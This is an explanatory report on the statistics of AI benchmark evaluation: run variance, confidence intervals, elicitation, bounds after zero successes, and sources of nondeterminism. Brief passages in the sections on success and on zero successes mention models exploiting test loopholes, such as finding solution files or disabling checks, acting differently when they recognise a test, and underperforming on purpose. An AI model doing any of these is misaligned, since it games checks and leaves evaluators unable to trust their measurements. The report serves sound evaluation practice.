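# Reporting AI evaluation results: how many numbers to give and what one benchmark run shows

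## What an evaluation produces and what a reported score is

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The most common kind uses a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Benchmarks cover school mathematics, programming, graduate-level science and many other subjects. The evaluator marks each question (or "item") separately. A run is one pass of the model through all the questions under fixed settings. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can get a question right in one run and wrong in the next, which is why evaluators often do several runs.

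Together the outcomes form a results table, but readers usually see only a score, such as 62%. They take it as evidence of the model's capability, meaning what it can do under suitable conditions. Capability can't be observed directly, so readers have to infer it from whatever performance the evaluator chose to report. Two questions therefore matter to anyone who publishes or relies on such a score: how many numbers the evaluator should keep from the table, and what a single run can establish about the model's capability.

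### From table to score

The results table has a row for each question and a column for each run. A cell holds 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, or a grade in between where the marking rule gives partial credit. An invented table with four questions and three runs might look like this:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Question 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
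| Question 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The score is 50%, the average of all twelve cells. Evaluation software usually computes it in two steps. By default, Inspect, a widely used program from the UK AI Security Institute, averages the runs for each question and then averages over the questions, according to its documentation, *Scoring Metrics*. If every question has the same number of runs, averaging the columns first gives the same result.

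All three runs score 50%, even though the model solved question 2 and missed question 3 in the first run and did the reverse in the second. The score also depends on the rule for combining the cells. The same table gives 75% if one success in three attempts is enough for a question to count, and 25% if all three attempts must succeed.

Real tables are much larger. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, with two versions of the prompt and five runs of each. Their table has 15,840 cells, or 495 for each model under each prompt. Each cell is itself a summary, because it records only whether the site's automatic judge accepted the program. A wrong answer, a program that ran out of time and a reply with no code are all recorded as 0. In 7.3% of the cells, the program failed because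 it ran out of time.

### The case for a short summary

Statisticians have long defended discarding most of this data. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, called the reduction of data the object of statistical methods. Because a mass of data is usually "incapable of entering the mind", the statistician replaces it with relatively few quantities that hold as much of the relevant information as possible. Hand (2015), in *From evidence to understanding*, a commentary on Fisher's paper, ties relevance to the objective, so nobody can judge a summary without knowing what it is for.

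If a model had the same chance of success on every question, and no attempt influenced another, the total number of successes alone would contain all the information in the table about that chance. Fisher named this property sufficiency. Actual benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, so the first condition fails, though this may not matter to a reader who wants only the average.

A single number is also practical. Ranking models requires one number for each, because if two models have two numbers each, each model can come out ahead on one. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives an invented example of a buyer choosing between two models, "Galleon" and "Dreadnought". Galleon leads by 2.5 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark and trails by 3.1 and 2.7 points on two others. The six scores leave the buyer unsure, but the buyer still has to choose one model.

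The other limit is readers' attention. For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues collected more than 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. People use such results for deployment decisions, regulatory assessments and scientific claims, but very few of them could work through the tables behind even a handful. Reuel and colleagues nonetheless object to the usual format of model, benchmark and score, because it hides which parts of a benchmark a model did well or badly on. Government evaluators take a middle position. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts summary statistics as useful for headline comparisons but calls them insufficient on their own, and tells evaluators to keep the full logs. Evaluators can provide a headline score and also keep full logs, so the disagreement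 is mostly about what to report between the two.

### Expected score, chance and systematic effects

Fisher complained that his colleagues used the same name for the true value they wanted to know and the estimate they had calculated. The word "score" can cause the same confusion. The score is the average in the evaluator's table. The expected score is the value that average would approach over a very large number of runs under the same settings. A model with an expected score of 50% might score 47% on one run and 52% on the next.

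Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, give each question its own success probability, the chance that one attempt at it succeeds. The expected score on a fixed set of questions is the average of these probabilities. Miller writes the outcome on a question as the sum of an expected part and a chance part. If the success probability is 0.7, a success (1) is 0.7 plus 0.3, and a failure (0) is 0.7 minus 0.7. Over many attempts, the chance parts average out to roughly zero.

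Variance measures how large the chance parts tend to be. It is the average squared distance from the expected value. For an outcome of 0 or 1 with success probability *p*, it equals *p* × (1 − *p*), which is 0.21 when *p* is 0.7. The variance is largest when *p* is 0.5, where it is 0.25, and it is zero for a question that the model always or never solves.

The standard error is the typical distance, due to chance alone, between an estimate and the quantity it estimates. For 100 independent outcomes, each with a success probability of 0.5, the variance of the average is 0.25 divided by 100, so the standard error is the square root of that, 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses this figure to show that if one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, the difference is well within what chance produces. Halving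 the standard error takes four times as many outcomes.

A 95% confidence interval usually runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. For a score of 50% with a standard error of 5 points, that is roughly 40% to 60%. The 95% means that if evaluators repeated the evaluation many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Miller assumes that each repetition uses new questions from a large unseen pool. An evaluator who cares only about the questions already in the benchmark needs a different calculation, which often gives a narrower interval.

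None of this arithmetic accounts for a systematic effect, which is a shift in the score caused by a fixed choice such as the prompt or the grading rule. For example, if a grader rejects every correct answer written as a fraction and this lowers the expected score by 4 points, averaging a thousand runs won't remove the error. The research organisation Epoch AI found a real discrepancy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its 16 runs of a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 55% ± 3 percentage points, while the reported figure for the same model was 65%. The gap is more than three times the stated margin, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different evaluation settings but could not trace the exact cause, because people who report benchmark results often omit the prompt and the temperature (the setting that controls how randomly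 a model chooses words).

Systematic effects can also make a score a bad guide to capability. On the same benchmark, where blind guessing would earn 25%, Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs because it put its answers in the wrong format and received no credit for them. More runs would have made the average more precise, but not a better measure of the model's scientific knowledge.

### Two models with the same expected score

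Chance causes a subtler difficulty too, and two invented models make it visible. Both take a benchmark of 100 questions.

- **Model S** always solves 40 of the questions, never solves another 40, and solves each of the remaining 20 half the time.
- **Model V** solves every question half the time.

S and V both have an expected score of 50%. S always answers 40 questions correctly and is expected to get half of another 20, while V is expected to get half of all 100. But their capabilities are very different. A user who can check answers and retry will eventually get a correct answer from V to any of the 100 questions, whereas S will always fail on 40 of them. S is more dependable on the 40 questions it always answers correctly, since V can fail on any question.

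Suppose an evaluator runs each model once on every question. S produces its 40 successes and 40 failures, and the other 20 questions split about evenly. V produces about 50 of each, as if by 100 coin tosses. Either way, the evaluator gets a column of about fifty 1s and fifty 0s, in which a 1 from a question the model always solves looks the same as a 1 from a lucky attempt. Measures of repeated success don't help, because with only one attempt per question they all reduce to plain accuracy, as Tironi and colleagues point out.

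The total does provide slight evidence of whether the model is S or V. S always scores between 40 and 60, while V scores outside that range in about 3.5% of runs, so a total of 38 would rule out S. A total of exactly 50 is about twice as likely from S as from V, but that is weak evidence, useful only to someone who already knows that the model must be one of these two. Even this evidence disappears if the 100 questions are drawn at random from a large pool in which S always solves 40%, never solves 40% and solves the rest half the time. S then has a 50% chance of solving each randomly drawn question, as V does, and the two models' columns have identical statistical properties.

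*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) shows the general result for coins with unknown biases. Tossing each coin *t* times gives information about only the first *t* moments of the biases, which are the average bias, the average of its square, and so on up to the *t*-th power. If each question is a coin and each run is a toss, one run gives information about the average success probability but not about how the probabilities spread around it. A second run adds information about the average square, which is the chance that the model solves a question both times. That chance is 45% for S and 25% for V.

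So a little repetition separates the two models quickly. The table gives the expected counts out of 100 questions:

| | Model S | Model V |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in one run | 50 | 50 |
| Questions solved in both of two runs | 45 | 25 |
| Questions with the same outcome in both of two runs | 90 | 50 |
| Questions with the same outcome in all of five runs | about 81 | about 6 |

Two runs of S must agree on at least 80 questions. V could reach 80 only by luck, since 80 is six standard deviations above its expected 50. Testers can rarely repeat a test this way with people. Wang observes that humans cannot completely forget their previous thoughts, whereas a language model can answer the same question again with no trace of its earlier attempt.

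The models that Zhou and colleagues tested look much more like S than like V. On average, 79.7% of the programming problems had the same outcome in all five runs, close to the 81% that S would produce. The resemblance may not carry over to other benchmarks, because the temperature was fairly low, which makes a model more likely to repeat its answers, and most of the problems were either easy or too hard for a given model. Zhou and colleagues add that one run was not enough to estimate the split between steady and changeable questions, but two or three were.

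A milder version of the contrast appears between two tasks in one collection. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards institute, describes a group of models that averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables of data and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. Compared with the logic problems, the models were more consistent on the table problems across repeated attempts at the same question, but their success varied more from question to question.

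## Deciding what the score is meant to show

Whether the difference between models S and V matters depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. A company that will ask a model each question only once may need only the 50% score, while someone worried about misuse will care that V eventually solves every question. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells independent evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose a benchmark. It also asks them to define in advance the specific ability they want to measure, such as answering graduate-level science questions, and to state what the definition leaves out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that France's evaluation institute, a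 member of the Network, suggests starting from the decision the work will inform and asking which results would change it.

### Four possible targets

A reported number can stand for any of four quantities. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* names two of them. Benchmark accuracy is the model's expected score on the specific questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its expected score on the wider population of questions the benchmark represents. The third quantity is how well the model typically performs in use, with the prompts, tools and safeguards its users will have. The fourth is the most it can do when someone works hard to get the best out of it.

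Benchmark accuracy is enough when the only questions of interest are those in the benchmark. Wang's examples are a driving theory test with published questions and specific, important open problems. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) describes another case, in which language models sort research abstracts for literature reviews. If researchers have the correct label and the model's label for every abstract in a review, they have the complete population, so sampling error does not apply. Run variance remains, because the model might sort some abstracts differently on a second run. If the researchers instead test the model on a random subset to decide whether it can handle the rest, they need a confidence interval that accounts for the random choice of abstracts.

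Most benchmark questions don't matter in themselves, since their answers are already known. Readers care about the score because it suggests how the model would do on other questions, so the usual target is generalized accuracy. The target is less clear when two models are compared. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) treats a comparison on the same problems as one of benchmark accuracy, whereas Wang wants most evaluations to account for the choice of questions. The two positions fit different claims. "This model did better on the benchmark" needs less evidence than "this model is better at mathematics", and NIST points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

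The two accuracies can also differ in value. If the benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, the model may do better on them than on unseen questions. Its benchmark accuracy would then be higher than its generalized accuracy, and running the benchmark more times wouldn't reveal the gap.

Anyone deciding whether to deploy a model needs to know how it typically performs. To measure this, the Network advises evaluators to make the test resemble actual use, for example by testing a customer service assistant with realistic prompts and conversations. Even then, the model may perform differently in deployment. Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to draft NIST guidance, cites a growing number of field reports in which AI agents did worse in deployment than on benchmarks. The response draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models and describes its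 own findings as preliminary. A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests that it is being tested.

Risk assessments usually try to measure the most a model can do, so the evaluator may switch off safeguards and tune the prompt to the model. AISI disabled the safeguards when it tested OpenAI's models on a simulated corporate network, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. When evaluators compare models, the Network wants them to mark all answers by the same rules, but whether every model should get the same prompt depends on the aim of the evaluation. If a prompt suits a model badly, the score reveals little about what the model could do with a better prompt.

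### The same data, four uncertainties

Suppose an evaluator runs model S five times on its 100 questions and gets an average of exactly 50%. The 500 outcomes support very different statements about the four targets:

| Target | What the data support |
|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | About 48% to 52% |
| Generalized accuracy | About 41% to 59% |
| Typical performance in use | No interval, without knowing what users will ask and how |
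| The most S can do | At least about 59 of the 100 questions, with no useful upper limit |

For benchmark accuracy, the only randomness comes from the 20 questions that S solves half the time, and the standard error is 1 percentage point. For generalized accuracy, the evaluator must also allow for which questions were drawn, since another 100 from the same pool might include 45 that S always solves, or only 35. That raises the standard error to 4.6 points.

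A common shortcut treats the 500 outcomes as 500 independent coin tosses, which gives an interval of about 46% to 54%. This interval is about twice as wide as it should be for benchmark accuracy and about half as wide as it should be for generalized accuracy. Ye notes that Zhou and colleagues found the same two mismatches in their programming tests.

Typical performance depends on the mix of questions users ask, which is not in the table and which the evaluator cannot learn from more runs. If 70% of users' questions are of the kind S always solves, 10% are of the kind it never solves and the rest are of the kind it solves half the time, S will answer 80% of them correctly.

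The figure of 59 is the number of questions S can be expected to solve at least once in five runs, including the 40 it always solves and nearly all of the toss-ups. The upper limit is open because S may still have a small chance of solving a question it has failed five times. Ye shows that whenever a model has failed some problems every time, the upper bound on the share of problems it can ever solve stays close to 100%.

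### The population behind the questions

The interval for generalized accuracy rests on the assumption, which Miller also makes, that the benchmark's questions are a random draw from a larger pool, called a superpopulation in statistics. Nobody can list its members, and Wang describes it as "unobservable".

However, hardly any benchmark comes from such a draw. Benchmark authors write questions or collect them from exams and websites, then keep the ones that suit their purpose. They rarely say what the full population is, so it is unclear what the interval refers to. Bowyer and colleagues (2025) add in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the questions are often not independent. Ten questions about the same passage, for example, provide less information than ten unrelated ones, so a formula that assumes independence tends to give too narrow an interval.

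Biased selection does more damage than a small sample. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation that estimated average user satisfaction from a sample that over-represented responses users had rejected. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. The paper recommends probability sampling, in which every task has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Evaluators who score only part of a benchmark to save money can easily do this, but they often use a subset chosen by a statistical model fitted to other language models' results. A random subset supports conclusions about the whole benchmark, but it doesn't show what the benchmark itself represents.

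The objection weakens generalized accuracy but doesn't rule it out. Its interval shows roughly how much the score might change if the same authors put together a second set of questions in the same way, and a claim about other questions should allow for at least that much variation. The interval doesn't account for bias in the authors' choices, such as a preference for questions that earlier models failed. Evaluators who want readers to generalize should therefore state which population of questions they mean and how the benchmark's questions were selected.

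### From performance to capability

Saying that a model has a capability requires a further inference, from what it did to what it is able to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". Both "reliably" and "tried" need interpretation. For instance, Model V can solve every question on a lenient reading of "reliably" and none on a strict one, so an evaluator who says that a model "can" do something should state the success rate they mean.

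The word "tried" matters because many failures have little to do with ability. The model may have misunderstood the instructions, refused for safety reasons or lacked a working tool, or its host may have served a degraded version. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a base model (one not yet trained to follow instructions) that could not answer a psychological test in the required format. The probabilities it assigned to the possible answers could still show the relevant ability.

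Elicitation means removing such obstacles. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several techniques, including better prompts, access to a command line or the internet, and generating several answers and choosing the best. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR found elicitation made much more difference than the model version on some AI agent tasks, and concludes that a capability claim without details of the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration.

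The amount of computation allowed per task can matter just as much. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model could complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). About 8% of another set of cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, AISI treats the score as a lower bound. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that typical published budgets held models back on very hard mathematics and cybersecurity, but much less on a medical benchmark and two software engineering ones.

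Elicitation can also make a model look too good. An evaluator who tries fifty prompts on the same questions and reports the best result is partly reporting luck. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends splitting the questions into three sets. The evaluator explores with a few questions, tunes the settings on 70% to 80% of the benchmark, and uses the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. These percentages are a rule of thumb, and they make the final score less precise, which matters most for small benchmarks. With 25 questions left out of 100, the standard error for a model that scores 50% doubles from 5 percentage points to 10. The Network also asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and rejected, so that others can judge whether the model was tested fairly.

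### What a success shows

A success shows that the model can do the task under the test conditions only if the evaluator has ruled out other explanations. The model may have guessed or memorised the answer, or the grader may have accepted a wrong one. The Network also warns that models may exploit loopholes, for example by finding a solution file left in the test environment or disabling a check that the program would have failed.

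A model could not plausibly complete a long network attack by guessing, but the test conditions still limit what its success shows. AISI's simulated network, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. It also reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is strong evidence that the model can compromise such a network under those conditions, and weaker evidence that it could do the same to a company with active defenders.

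One success can be enough to show that a model is capable when the task is hard and failure is the normal outcome. Wang says that nobody would object to a sample size of one if a model solved an important open problem. To use invented numbers, suppose a capable model would solve the problem in one attempt out of five, while an incapable one would appear to solve it, through a grading error, in one attempt out of 10,000. A success is then 2,000 times as likely from the capable model as from the incapable one, while a failure is 0.8 times as likely and so barely changes the odds.

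Wang argues that this does not excuse very small benchmarks in general. If the problems are so hard that a single success would be astonishing, most tests will end in failure and provide almost no information. If models succeed fairly often, successes are no longer astonishing and the usual statistics apply. For example, if two models solve 20% and 25% of such problems, the standard error of the difference between their scores on 100 problems is about 6 points, assuming their results are independent. The evaluator could therefore easily rank them in the wrong order.

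Wang suggests getting more information from each problem instead. Human examiners learn a lot from a few hard questions because they look at how the candidate reached the answer and whether it seems memorised. An automated benchmark usually scores hours of work as just a 1 or a 0.

### When the model never succeeds

Tests of dangerous capabilities often end with no successes. With 0 successes in 60 attempts, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that success is impossible. It is better to find the highest success rate that would still leave a reasonable chance of 60 failures in a row. If the success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, that chance is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. It falls to 5% when *p* is 4.9%, so 4.9% is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. For larger numbers of attempts, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound. Kaur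 (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this kind of bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

A low success rate may be little comfort if an attacker can keep trying. The last column of the table gives the chance of at least one success in 100 further independent attempts, if the true rate is at the upper bound:

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on success rate | Chance of a success in 100 more |
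|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

A model can score 0 out of 60 and still be almost certain to succeed for an attacker who keeps trying. Even 299 failures in a row don't show that the success rate is zero, because a model with a true rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of producing them, according to *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026).

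If a model fails all 60 attempts at one task, the result puts an upper bound on its success rate on that task. With one failed attempt at each of 60 tasks, the bound applies only to the average success rate across them, and the model might still solve one of the tasks half the time without that average reaching 1%. If a broken tool caused all 60 failures, the attempts were not independent evidence about the model, and the bound applies only to the model using that broken tool.

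The bound also applies only to the elicitation used. Evaluators who tested models on The Last Ones with budgets below 30 million tokens could have collected thousands of failures and calculated a bound very close to zero. AISI later found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. The bound also doesn't carry over to a new model. The news site The Decoder reports that a newer version of Mythos solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, although no earlier model had passed it.

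Kaur's analysis suggests that better elicitation often strengthens the evidence more than extra attempts do. In one hypothetical example, a testing procedure draws out the harmful behaviour 90% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is acceptably safe. An attempt that draws out no harmful behaviour is therefore nine times as likely if the model is safe. If the evaluator instead used a fixed set of prompts, with rates of 0.1% and 0.05% per prompt, equally strong evidence would require about 4,400 prompts without a harmful answer. In practice, evaluators rarely know how often their procedure would succeed with a dangerous model, and a model that recognises the test might underperform on purpose.

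When a model never succeeds at a task, an evaluator can still report a useful result, such as "no success in 60 attempts, with safeguards disabled and 50 million tokens per attempt". Together with the upper bound on the success rate and a description of the tools and prompts, this lets readers judge whether a capable model would probably have succeeded. Sixty failures do not support the much stronger claim that the model cannot do the task.

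## Running the same test again: how much scores move

A second run of a test will usually give a different score, even when the questions, the prompt and every other setting stay the same. Most published scores for AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, come from one run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) repeated runs to find out how much one score depends on luck.

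### Ten runs of the same 500 tasks

The experiment used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must resolve a reported issue in an existing program. Automated tests decide whether it succeeded. The experiment covered three models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (the same model with further training for programming) and the larger Devstral-2. Each model worked in two harnesses, the minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. In each harness it ran at two temperatures, the one its developers suggest and 0, at which a model always picks the most probable next token. Each of the twelve configurations ran all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

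Four of the twelve configurations show the pattern:

| Model and harness | Temperature | Average score | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 | 28.8% to 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 | 18.2% to 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 | 21.4% to 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 19.8% to 25.2% |

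The standard deviation is the typical distance of a single run from the average. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points across the twelve configurations, while the gap between the best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The gap tends to grow with the number of runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of ten runs are about three standard deviations apart on average, and the best and worst of a hundred are about five apart. Because the standard deviation doesn't depend on the number of runs in this way, it is the better figure to apply to other tests.

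Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores steadier. The standard deviation stayed the same or rose in all six pairings of model and harness. The rises are only weak evidence that temperature 0 makes scores vary more, because a standard deviation computed from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter. But the setting clearly lowered DeepSWE-preview's score, by 11 points in nano-agent, while Devstral-2's score barely changed.

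### Why identical settings give different results

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token and, at any temperature above 0, draws one at random, so two answers to the same question soon differ.

At temperature 0, the model doesn't pick tokens at random, but their probabilities can still shift slightly between runs. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

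Researchers disagree about why the order of the additions differs between two identical requests. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, point to the parallel threads of a graphics processor (GPU), whose scheduling can change the order. Thinking Machines disagrees, because the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gives exactly the same numbers every time. It attributes the difference to batching, in which a server processes many users' requests together. The server's software splits up the sums differently depending on how many requests there are, so the reply to one user depends on how busy the server is.

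They tested this by sending a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the researchers switched to software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. This is strong evidence for their explanation, at least on that server. In a separate speed test, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds to do work that the standard software did in 26. Evaluators who use a model through someone else's server can't make this change themselves.

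Rounding errors are tiny, so at temperature 0 they matter only when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model chose "have" instead. At higher temperatures, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly any effect near 0 or 1. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 removes most of the problem. Yuan and colleagues ran one small reasoning model at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a US mathematics contest, its scores had a standard deviation of 9 points with a common 16-bit format and zero with 32 bits.

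Agents' scores can also vary because the environment they act on can change between runs. For instance, a tool may respond more slowly or a website may change its pages. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents Arabic-language models, avoids part of this variation in one web-search test by giving every model the same fixed collection of 100,195 documents. The provider of a hosted model can also change its software or routing without notice. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) fixed the agent versions and model names but could not control the provider's systems, so the variation it measured includes the effects of any such changes.

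Small differences grow because each new token depends on the text the model has already written. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of attempts at the same task and found that they diverged within the first 1% of the text. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median pair diverged at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and at token 56 at temperature 0.

In one pair, Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to the web framework Django at temperature 0. The two attempts were identical for the first 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first attempt searched a single file, whose location the model had assumed, and put code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed the tests. One pair cannot prove that the choice of verb decided the outcome, since the attempts also differed at many later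 points. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more, because a difference has more steps in which to grow, but they did not test this by comparing tasks of different lengths.

However, runs that take different steps often end with the same result. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect the limits of what users have authorised, includes a small check in which two models each ran 15 pairs of scenarios five times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same outcome in all five runs for 80% of the pairs, and Qwen 3.6 Plus for 93%.

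### A three-point gain

Suppose a developer changes an agent, runs the benchmark once and scores 3 points more than before. If the change did nothing and each run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in the SWE-Bench experiment, the difference between the two runs has a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points, because their variances add. The second run would then score at least 3 points higher about 8% of the time, and at least 2 points higher about 17% of the time.

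The odds get worse if the developer tries several changes and keeps the best. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which describes a test kit for small coding agents, reports that when five variants no better than the original are each tested, the highest-scoring one beats the original by 2.4 points on average, through luck alone.

Readers can apply the same arithmetic to published tables. *Jais 3* reports SWE-Bench Verified scores from one run per task and treats differences of less than one point as ties. Its 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.4% and Qwen3.8-27B scored 73.5%, so Qwen3.8-27B leads under that rule. If these models' scores vary as much between runs as those of the models Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the 1.1-point gap is about half a standard deviation, and one point is much too small a margin for separating a lead from a tie.

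More runs help, though small improvements need many of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of Δ points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, an evaluator needs about this many runs of each system:

*n* = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the run-to-run standard deviation, 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real improvement. With σ at 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 5-point improvement takes 2 runs of each system, a 2-point improvement takes 9 and a 1-point improvement takes 36.

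Noisy runs can still rank systems consistently when their scores are far apart. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which asks agents to make programs faster, tested eight agents three times. The leader scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%, a wider spread than any in the SWE-Bench experiment. The same agents still came first, second and last every time, and only agents with similar averages swapped places.

### Fewer questions, wider spread

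How far a score moves between runs depends mainly on the number of questions and on how many of them the model solves in some runs and fails in others. If the outcomes within a run are independent, the standard deviation of the score is √(*v*/*n*), where *n* is the number of questions, *v* is the average of *p* × (1 − *p*) over all questions, and *p* is the model's probability of solving a given question.

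This formula gives an upper limit on the spread for a given average score, reached when every question has the same success probability. This is the case for model V, whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. Model S has the same average but varies on only 20 of its 100 questions, so its standard deviation is 2.2 points.

The table compares this limit with the spread in several experiments. The mathematics results are for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and come from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). The OSWorld result is for GPT-6 Astra using a desktop computer and comes from *cua-speedrun* (2026).

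| Benchmark | Questions | Runs | Average score | Standard deviation, in points | Upper limit, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 10 | 28.7% | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 10 | 71.5% | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| OSWorld (selection) | 50 | 5 | 90.4% | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, 12 configurations | 500 | 10 | 16% to 64% | 0.7 to 1.8 | 1.7 to 2.2 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 3 | 84.9% | 0.3 | 1.6 |

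AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each and report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on small tests. If chance is the only cause, the standard deviation on 30 independent questions can't exceed 9.1 points, so the 15-point figure may be the gap between the best and worst runs. In their later results on AIME 2024, from ten runs of each model, standard deviations reach 8.9 points. Variation this large is enough to undermine some claims of progress. The developers of OpenRS, a training method, reported gains of 10% to 15% on AIME and two other tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues retested it and found no significant improvement over the original model.

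A few repetitions can understate how much scores vary. On OSWorld, GPT-6 Astra scored 91.62% three times in a row, then 87.62% and 89.62% on the next two runs. An evaluator who stopped after the first three would have measured no variation. The figure of 0.3 for MATH500 also comes from three runs, so it may well be too low.

Averaging several runs divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of runs. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two sets of five runs can differ on AIME 2025. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, averages of five runs have one of 2.2 points, and two such averages will typically be about 3 points apart. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for tests this small.

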